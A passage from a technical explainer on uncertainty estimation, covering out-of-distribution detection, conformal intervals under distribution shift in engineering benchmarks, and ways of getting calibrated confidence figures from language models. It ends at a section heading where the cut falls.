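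Changing the target from unfamiliar inputs to mistakes doesn't give the detector new information. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar dog for a cat, a score that fails to flag the dog as unfamiliar will also fail to flag the mistake. The main benefit is in testing, because Guérin and colleagues found that the detectors best at finding unfamiliar inputs were not always best at finding mistakes. A developer who cares about mistakes should therefore measure those. They also suggest leaving out misclassified training cases when fitting a detector, since these are poor examples of safe inputs. For one simple detector, this raised the share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77% without more false alarms.

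### Which score works best where

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on two main types of network: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer that they fine-tuned after pretraining. They used four small and medium-sized image datasets and sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar ones in CLIP's features. These scores most often led or tied for the lead:

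| What the score has to find | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on familiar images | MSP and similar scores | MSP and similar scores |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy, max logit | No clear leader |
| Middle group | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far unfamiliar images | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual and ViM, among others |

CTM compares the direction of an input's features with the class averages, fDBD estimates the distance to the boundary between classes, and NNGuide adjusts the classifier's score by the input's similarity to nearby training cases. The scores that did best on the vision transformer instead keep only the main patterns of variation in the training features and measure how much of the new input those patterns do not account for.

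Mahalanobis distance often works better when every feature vector is first scaled to the same length. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scaling improved results in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the vision transformer, though the scaled version was rarely among the best methods on these datasets. On ImageNet, it ranked first more often than any other score. Rozumnyi and colleagues likewise found that the scaled version or a close variant came first for six of their eight ImageNet classifiers.

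The pattern seems to depend on how tightly each class's features cluster around their average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this kind to shortlist about eight of 22 scores for a new network, without using any unfamiliar data. They fitted the rule on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The best score on the shortlist closed 55–80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best of all 22. On 47 ImageNet models, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

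A developer therefore has to compare scores on the network that will be used. MSP, energy and scaled Mahalanobis distance take little enough computation to include every time. The comparison needs at least two kinds of unfamiliar input, one for choosing the score and a different one for testing it. Both should include some inputs that closely resemble the known classes and some that are obviously different. The developer should set the threshold according to how many flagged inputs staff can check in a day, because accepting 95% of familiar inputs means 500 false alarms for every 10,000 of them.

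## Testing the methods on steadily less familiar data

A developer can test uncertainty estimates first on held-out cases that differ a little from the training set and then on cases that differ a lot. Lawal and colleagues did this with 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time.

### Splitting along the variable that will change

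The developer first asks which variable will differ in use. Engineers often approve a concrete mix for its long-term strength after testing only young specimens, so for concrete the variable is age. Lawal and colleagues chose one such variable for each dataset and cut the data at a threshold:

| Quantity to predict | Training side | Held-out side |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
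| Heating load of a building | Glazing (window area) up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Resistance of a yacht's hull | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | One type of fault | Two types of fault |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

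For the test without shift, they split the training side at random, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. For hard shift, they trained on one side of the cut and tested on the other. In the first five datasets this is extrapolation, because the held-out values lie entirely outside the training range. In the last two it is conditional shift, because the inputs largely overlap but their relation to the answer changes.

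Between these two tests comes soft shift, where the old and new data overlap but in different proportions. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a case lies above the average on the chosen variable. The case goes into the training data with probability

$$P(\text{training} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}$$

and otherwise into the test data. A case one standard deviation below average has an 82% chance of landing in the training data, and a case one standard deviation above has an 18% chance. In the first five datasets the selection depends only on an input, so this is a pure covariate shift. The true density ratio is then known, up to a constant, as $e^{1.5z}$, and researchers can check how much harm comes from having to estimate it.

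Developers in other fields need to split their data differently. In *SPARC* (2026), a study of materials discovery, researchers trained a model on catalyst records with cobalt levels 1 to 3 and held out levels 4 to 7. Drug companies can split their data by date, and *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) found that calibration worsened as later compounds became less chemically similar to those in the calibration set. When no single variable stands out, a developer can group similar cases and hold out one group at a time. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped crystals by the arrangement of atoms around each atom. For most of their datasets, they chose the number of groups that made the errors largest, so their scores describe a difficult case rather than a typical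 one.

### Keeping the new answers out of tuning

To choose each method's settings, such as the size of a network, Lawal and colleagues split the training rows again, 80/20. They tried three to 12 settings per method and kept the one with the best Winkler score on the 20%. They never used answers from the shifted data.

Using those answers would have made the methods look better than they are, and even indirect use inflates scores. In a scenario from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model scored 92% on a test set that had guided 50 choices and 86% on untouched data. Weighted conformal prediction was the only method in the benchmark that received anything from the new source, and it used the new inputs to estimate its weights.

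### Coverage at each level

Earlier sections introduced most of the 12 methods. Quantile methods, which are new here, directly predict the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the answer's distribution. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) then adjusts that range using calibration cases. NGBoost uses decision trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation. The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets and five repeated runs, along with the average interval width under hard shift as a share of the target's full range.

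| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
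| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR (answered cases only) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

Without shift, the four conformal methods had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Soft shift lowered most coverage averages only modestly, but coverage in the worst group was usually 5–10 percentage points below the average. In the concrete, yacht and ship datasets, the groups were bands of the shift variable, so the average didn't show how quickly coverage fell with distance from the training data.

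Under hard shift, the intervals from the 11 methods that always answer contained the true value 40% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the method. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in the quality of these methods' intervals, though seven datasets are too few to rule one out. The conformal Gaussian process had the highest average coverage of the 11, but its coverage was 100% on the concrete data and only 32% on the yacht data.

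The type of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two with conditional shift. Two datasets are not enough to conclude that conditional shift is usually milder, and it can be harder to notice. On the air-quality data, CQR's monthly coverage was 86–93% from December to March, while the tested methods covered 93–97% of held-out hours from the earlier months. Validating the sensor model on those earlier months would not have warned a developer about the lower coverage.

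Coverage tended to fall most where prediction error grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two changes across 77 pairs of method and dataset. Even the methods with the smallest errors under hard shift (split conformal, NGBoost and the quantile forest) covered only 40–55% of the true values, because their intervals hardly widened as the errors grew.

### Why the intervals missed

The heating-load data show how different models extrapolate. They come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* (2012), a set of 768 simulated buildings based on 12 shapes. Heating load rises with glazing, and at 40% glazing the average was 25.4 kWh/m². In one run, models trained on buildings with at most 25% glazing gave these averages for 40%:

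| Model | Predicted heating load (kWh/m²) |
|---|---|
| Quantile forest and CQR | 22.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 24.5 |
| Gaussian process | 21.9 |

A tree model sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether glazing exceeds 15%, and gives every case in the same final group the same prediction. The last question about glazing must separate values found in the training data, so a building with 40% glazing lands in the same group as one with 25%. The forest and CQR, which is also built on trees here, therefore still predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. Their intervals didn't change either, and the tree-based methods covered only 2–4% of the buildings. Calibration couldn't correct this, because it adjusts the interval by an amount learned where the predictions were right. On the yachts, where resistance climbs steeply beyond the training range, every tree-based method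 covered 0%.

A Gaussian process predicts from similar training cases and becomes less certain as the new input moves away from them. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation $\rho$ between the answers for two inputs, which shrinks with the distance between them. With a single noise-free training case whose answer is $y$, the prediction and its standard deviation are

$$\text{mean} = m + \rho\,(y-m), \qquad \text{sd} = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

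where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation the model assumes before it has any data. Far from the training case, $\rho$ approaches zero and the prediction returns to $m$, which is why the Gaussian process gave a lower heating load at 40% glazing than the forest did. The interval widens at the same time, but the kernel decides by how much. If one kernel assigns a correlation of 0.5 at some distance and another assigns 0.9, the standard deviations are $0.87s$ and $0.44s$, so the first interval is twice as wide.

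The training data contain no evidence about which kernel is right outside their range. On the ship data, the source of the earlier example of uselessly wide intervals, the intervals from a standard kernel covered every case, but coverage fell to 80% with the kernel selected by tuning. On the heating data, changing the kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%. A tree model proposed in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) switches gradually to a Gaussian process outside the training data. That should stop its intervals from staying the same width, but the width would again depend on the kernel.

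The deep ensemble came closest on heating load because its networks continued the upward trend. Across the datasets, its intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they contained only 60% of the true values. For example, if three errors are 2, 4 and 8 units and the intervals extend 1, 2 and 4 units either side of the prediction, the widths are in the right order but all three intervals miss. Doubling the widths would make each interval reach the true value. A developer with some true values from the new source could estimate how much to widen the intervals. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a scaling factor fitted on the old data would work.

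### Staying on target by abstaining

Under hard shift, weighted CQR abstained on 85% of cases, averaged over the datasets, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. It abstains by returning an infinite interval, which is the right response when there are no relevant calibration data. But abstaining doesn't make the remaining answers safe. The method answered only about eight concrete cases per run, and its intervals covered 67% of them.

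The method answered more often under conditional shift, where the inputs looked familiar. It answered 63% of the engine cases, with 97% coverage, and 32% of the air-quality cases, with 95% coverage. These results are encouraging, but the method's guarantee does not extend to conditional shift.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that a system can meet a guarantee about answered cases alone by abstaining on nearly everything. They require a system to answer at least a chosen share of the new cases and to keep errors among its answers below a limit. If it can't certify both, it refuses. Multiplying weighted CQR's 88% coverage by the share of cases it answered shows that, on average, only about 14% of the hard-shift cases received a finite interval that contained the true value.

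Weighted CQR also abstained under soft shift when the effective number of calibration cases was small. It abstained on 54% of the buildings, where the effective number was 12, and on 76% of the yachts, where it was seven. Both numbers are below the minimum of 19 for equally weighted cases. On the four datasets with an effective number above 120, it abstained on at most 1% of cases. Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced abstention, since the method abstained on 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with the estimated ones.

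### Calibrating on rows instead of whole engines

The engine data come from NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, in which each row records one operating cycle. The benchmark used 200 engines, averaging about 227 rows each. If a developer picks calibration rows at random, most engines will have rows in both the training and calibration sets. The model predicts engines it has trained on more accurately than new ones, so the calibration errors will be too small.

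Lawal and colleagues compared setting aside random rows with setting aside whole engines. Without any deliberate shift, split conformal's coverage of new engines was 96% with whole engines and 90% with random rows. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage was 90% with whole engines and 78% with random rows. The intervals from random rows looked better despite their lower coverage, because they were about a quarter narrower.

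The same mistake inflates the measured accuracy of medical models. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a leukaemia detector had an AUROC of 0.920 when images from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.880 when they could not. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) recommends treating accuracy from record-level splits as an upper bound.

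Keeping engines whole removes the leak but doesn't fully restore the conformal guarantee, because rows from the same engine still resemble one another. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give each of $K$ calibration engines the same total weight, however many rows it has:

$$\text{weight of each row from engine } k = \frac{1}{(K+1)\,N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of rows from engine $k$, and the remaining weight of $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite error for the new engine. The guarantee then holds if the engines are exchangeable with one another and the rows are exchangeable within each engine. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration engines, even if each one supplies hundreds of rows. The benchmark's proportions leave about 14 calibration engines in the single-fault data, so its good coverage there is an experimental result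 that does not follow from this guarantee.

### Tuning gains that vanish

Tuning helped when the new data resembled the old. The rank correlation between the improvement in Winkler score on the validation rows and the improvement on the test data was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of cases. The changes in score were often large but went in both directions. Choosing a new kernel made the conformal Gaussian process's score 419% worse on the ship data and 60% better on the heating data.

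One possible remedy is to split the available data again, for example by training on concrete up to 14 days old and choosing settings on specimens 14 to 28 days old. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did something similar when they held out each training domain in turn. The second split would at least favour settings that extrapolate well over a short distance, but the benchmark did not include it, and the relation may change again after 28 days.

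### Why more of the same data cannot help

Two relations between glazing and heating load could be identical up to 25% glazing but differ beyond it. At 40%, the average load could be 25 kWh/m² under one and 60 under the other. The training and calibration data are the same in both cases, so any method must return the same interval, and a narrow interval will miss in at least one of them. Collecting data on another million buildings with at most 25% glazing would not change this.

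Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) state formally in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that data do not determine the relation between input and answer outside the observed range, so extrapolation always needs an extra assumption. New inputs without answers don't remove the need for an assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that such inputs cannot determine a classifier's coverage for each class without a restriction on how the relation can change.

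Physical knowledge can supply the assumption. An engineer may know that resistance always rises with speed, for example. Pfister and Bühlmann propose a more general assumption, that the relation is never steeper or flatter outside the observed range than it is inside. If $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest slopes inside the range, then for any point $x$ above an observed point $x_0$,

$$f(x_0) + a\,(x-x_0) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f(x_0) + b\,(x-x_0)$$

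Suppose heating load rises by between 0.05 and 0.25 kWh/m² for each percentage point of glazing. The average load is 22.8 kWh/m² at 25% glazing, so at 40% it must lie between 23.6 and 26.6, which includes the observed 25.4. An interval for a single building must also allow for variation between buildings, so the method applies the same bounds to the upper and lower quantiles.

Pfister and Bühlmann tested it by predicting the foliage mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone from shell measurements. Ordinary 80% intervals had about the right coverage on random splits but covered too few outcomes on some splits along crown area or shell length. The bounded intervals kept their coverage but were somewhat too wide. Nobody can check the assumption from data inside the range, and it would probably fail for the yachts, because their resistance rises sharply at higher speeds.

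Measurements from the new range are better evidence. With 19 measured buildings at 40% glazing, a developer could build a 95% conformal interval from the largest of the 19 errors. Coverage may still be too low for some kinds of cases. In simulations from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), three methods with 200 calibration cases reached about 90% coverage overall but only 73–79% on harder cases. If the developer has neither measurements nor a defensible assumption, the system should abstain.

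### A protocol for developers

The benchmark is strong evidence that good coverage on a random split can disappear under extrapolation, but its averages do not predict how far coverage will fall elsewhere. Each dataset had one shift variable and one threshold. Three datasets came from simulators and one from towing-tank tests, and only the air-quality data followed a real deployment over time. The models were also small, with at most 3,000 training rows each. A developer can still copy the design:

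1. Choose the variable most likely to change in use, such as age, temperature, site or date. Keep all the rows from one engine, patient or sensor on the same side of every split.
2. Test on a random split, then on a split where the old and new data overlap in different proportions, then on a range or regime missing from training.
3. Train, tune and calibrate using only what will be available before deployment. If the shifted results lead to a change in the method, test the new version on another held-out range.
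4. At each level, report prediction error alongside the interval and group measures recommended earlier. For a method that can abstain, add the share of cases answered and the effective number of calibration cases.
5. Repeat the hardest test with several kernels or network designs. If coverage swings widely between them, the result depends on an assumption that the training data cannot check.
6. Write down the range the tests support, and what justifies any prediction outside it: a physical law, new measurements, or neither.

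## Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A classifier's last layer gives a probability for each class, and the largest is its confidence in its answer. A language model's last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of these probabilities is the chance that the whole answer is right.

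Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, explain why it is hard to recover the probability a model gives to an answer when it responds in free text. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model has a 40% chance of writing "Canberra", a 30% chance of "The capital is Canberra" and a 20% chance of "It's Canberra". The model has a 90% chance of answering Canberra, but no single wording has more than a 40% chance. Adding up the probabilities of every wording is generally infeasible, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Training on human ratings also distorts the token probabilities, as do the settings that control text generation.

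Access is another obstacle. Companies that sell the use of closed models often return only text, and few developers could afford to train an ensemble of large language models. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction still work on a language model's answers, but they need a score to start from. Developers mostly get one in these ways:

| Method | Procedure | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
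|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | A few tokens | Text only |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Several more full answers | Text only |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations | Almost none after training | Activations and labelled answers |

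### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens, each given the question $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. This product is nearly always small for long answers, so developers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is $0.36^{1/3} = 0.71$. Either figure can be low just because the model could have chosen another word with the same meaning.

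Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. The developer takes the probabilities of the option letters alone and rescales them to sum to one. If "A" has a probability of 0.60 and the other letters total 0.20, the confidence in A is 0.75. The developer can then adjust that figure with a temperature, as with any classifier.

But the method fails when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the next letter will almost certainly be C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence. They also couldn't get usable token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or the DeepSeek models, and GPT-4o returned only the five most likely tokens.

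### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is a probability that the model gives in words or figures when asked. Typically, the user asks for an answer and then for the chance that it is correct, as a number from 0 to 100. This method works with any model that returns text.

The model generates the confidence figure as text, like the rest of the answer, and the figure follows some patterns of human writing, such as rounding. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the share was 61%.

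### Agreement and semantic entropy

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, at least some of them are probably wrong. To measure how much the answers vary, the developer samples several with some randomness and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can judge. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" go in the same group.

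Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the entropy of the groups. In its simplest form, the share of samples in group $g$ serves as its probability $p_g$. Suppose ten answers include seven that mean Canberra, two that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne:

$$-\sum_g p_g \ln p_g = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would also give 2.30, even if they all meant Canberra.

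Entropy gives one value per question, so it is the same whether the system returns Canberra or Melbourne. To get a confidence figure for one answer, the developer can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 70% for Canberra and 10% for Melbourne.

Neither figure can reveal a mistake that the model repeats. If all ten answers are Sydney, the entropy is 0 and the agreement is 100%, just as if all ten were Canberra. More samples won't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how strongly the model favours its answer. If the randomness setting is too low, the model will give nearly the same answer every time, however weak its evidence.

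Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, separate the two sources of error. Let $C$ be the confidence a system reports, $S$ the true rate at which new samples would agree with the answer, and $Z$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\big|$$

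A developer can reduce the first term on the right without labels by sampling more answers. The second term is the gap between agreement and correctness. If samples agree 90% of the time on questions where the model is right only 60% of the time, even a perfect estimate of agreement overstates the model's accuracy by 30 points.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, which is a lot for models that reason at length. Zollo and colleagues reduce this by sampling two answers to each of many unlabelled questions and recording whether they agree. Suppose that among answers with a token-based score near 0.8, the second answer agreed 65% of the time. The system then reports 65% confidence for any new answer with that score, without further sampling. In tests with nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions, this method substantially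 improved calibration, but like repeated sampling, it fails to detect mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Probes

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is right. The developer collects answers, marks them, and usually fits a logistic regression:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}}$$

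Here $h$ contains the activations at a chosen point, such as just after the answer, and training sets $w$ and $b$. Running the probe takes almost no computation. Outside developers can usually build one only if the company that made the model has released the weights. Like any trained classifier, a probe can fail under distribution shift, so one trained on trivia questions needs to be tested on legal questions before anyone relies on it for them.

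### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in English. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting data. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right.

The average hides both underconfidence and overconfidence. On a set of science questions, o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. But o3 was underconfident on the same puzzles, getting 97% right with 82% confidence, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. The puzzle results come from only 86 questions, and the researchers compared question sets by difficulty after seeing the results.

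Another test, LifeEval, was designed to vary only the difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability for any guess. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

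Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. If confidence is a noisy signal that responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so the effect needs no special explanation such as vanity. A developer who moves a model to a harder subject should therefore expect its confidence to fall by less than its accuracy.

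Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Some of them may have memorised the life tables, since about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained strong signs of specific table values. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers dropped every response with such signs, but this left very few responses from those two models.

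### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others asked for precise calculations or for a particular word in a well-known book. The last group was practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each of 15 models answered every question three times. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

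Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than the volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and giving 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time.

The two models' lead over the volunteer is too small to mean much, and one person cannot represent people in general. The Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so giving 82.7% confidence every time would have scored 0.143. The volunteer got 70.5% right, so giving 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208. The actual confidence figures improved on these scores by 0.04 for Gemini and 0.10 for the volunteer. The volunteer's confidence figures therefore improved the score more, partly because there were more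 mistakes to flag.

The best models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to give 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right more often than that.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two steps. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the next step. Later it received its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well the confidence rating predicted each outcome:

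$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across eight models, four question sets and several versions of the prompts, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token probabilities. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.51–0.68. One of these models, Gemma 4 31B, gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one test.

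The gap alone doesn't prove much, because it could appear even if stated confidence contained only evidence about correctness. If the model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below 60%, that confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether its answer was correct (median 0.49). This suggests that stated confidence includes something besides evidence that the answer is right.

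The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven available comparisons. Among scores that need little compute, stated confidence may still be the best for reasoning models.

Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which seems to conflict with these results. But their models wrote out reasoning before choosing an option, which inflates the token probabilities. Kumaran used models without reasoning for the main comparison and measured how well each score sorted the answers, which calibration doesn't capture.

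Probes on Gemma 4 gave similar results. A probe on activations from just after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. Another probe predicted whether the model would later commit with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet been asked about committing. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a much better estimate of whether it is right.

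### Humanity's Last Exam

Many reports of a new model's calibration use Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions introduced by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's paper in *Nature*, asks each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. It reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

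$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

With the same bins, this is never smaller than ECE. An encyclopedia article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists later results from February 2026.

| Model | Source of result | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Nature* paper | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | *Nature* paper | 8.0% | 83% |
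| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Nature* paper | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | *Nature* paper | 25.3% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 list | 34.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 list | 45.9% | 50% |

On a newer leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model scores 54.8%, with an error of 39%. The second most accurate scores 46.5%, with an error of 20%.

The improvement is real but easy to overstate. The organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so those models were bound to have low accuracy, and any confident answer from them was probably wrong. Later models were not used to filter the questions. A model can also lower its error by giving lower confidence to everything. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that o3 had an error of 34%, compared with 83% for o1. When they replaced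 o3's confidence figures with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36%, only slightly worse.

The newest results can also be compared with random confidence, which gives an RMS error of about 29% when about half the answers are right. The most accurate model on the leaderboard has a higher error than that, and the second most accurate has a lower one.

Some of the measured overconfidence may come from mistakes in the answer key, because a confident correct answer counts as a mistake if the key is wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's organisers partly replicated this finding.

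### Other subjects, languages and wordings

Good calibration in one subject is weak evidence of good calibration in another. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave their confidence before and after solving each problem. Both were better calibrated on trivia than on logic, where GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.48 before solving the problems. Claude's confidence on logic was less reliable after it solved the problems, with its ECE rising from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70. A long chain of reasoning can apparently make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

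There is less evidence about how calibration varies between languages. Michael et al. and ffrench-Constant et al. used only English questions. Both models tested in *Beyond the Final Layer* were much worse calibrated outside English, so a developer should measure calibration separately in each language the system will serve.

Changing the prompt can change the confidence a model reports even when its accuracy stays the same. On simple arithmetic problems, o3 was right 97% of the time but gave an average confidence of 84%. Han and colleagues then asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer. It didn't supply the explanation, but its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%. Three other models' calibration errors did not change.

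Xia and colleagues tested rewording more broadly, with ten methods on 11 models. The methods included token probabilities, stated confidence and trained probes, but not agreement among samples. Most gave similar figures when the researchers reworded the prompt or the answer without changing its meaning. However, they also gave similar figures to answers with different meanings, at most one of which was likely to be right. A score may therefore stay steady under rewording because it does not depend on the answer.

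Ambiguous questions are especially a problem for methods that measure agreement between answers. If someone asks for a city on the Rhine, a model might answer Cologne seven times, Basel twice and Strasbourg once. The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, the same as in the Canberra example, but every answer is right. Each answer also has a low probability because the correct answers share the total. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite MAQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, as evidence that uncertainty estimates can get worse on such questions.

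Conversely, when a question has two possible meanings and the model always assumes the same one, the samples agree but may all answer a question the user didn't ask. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification.

### Where newer models have improved

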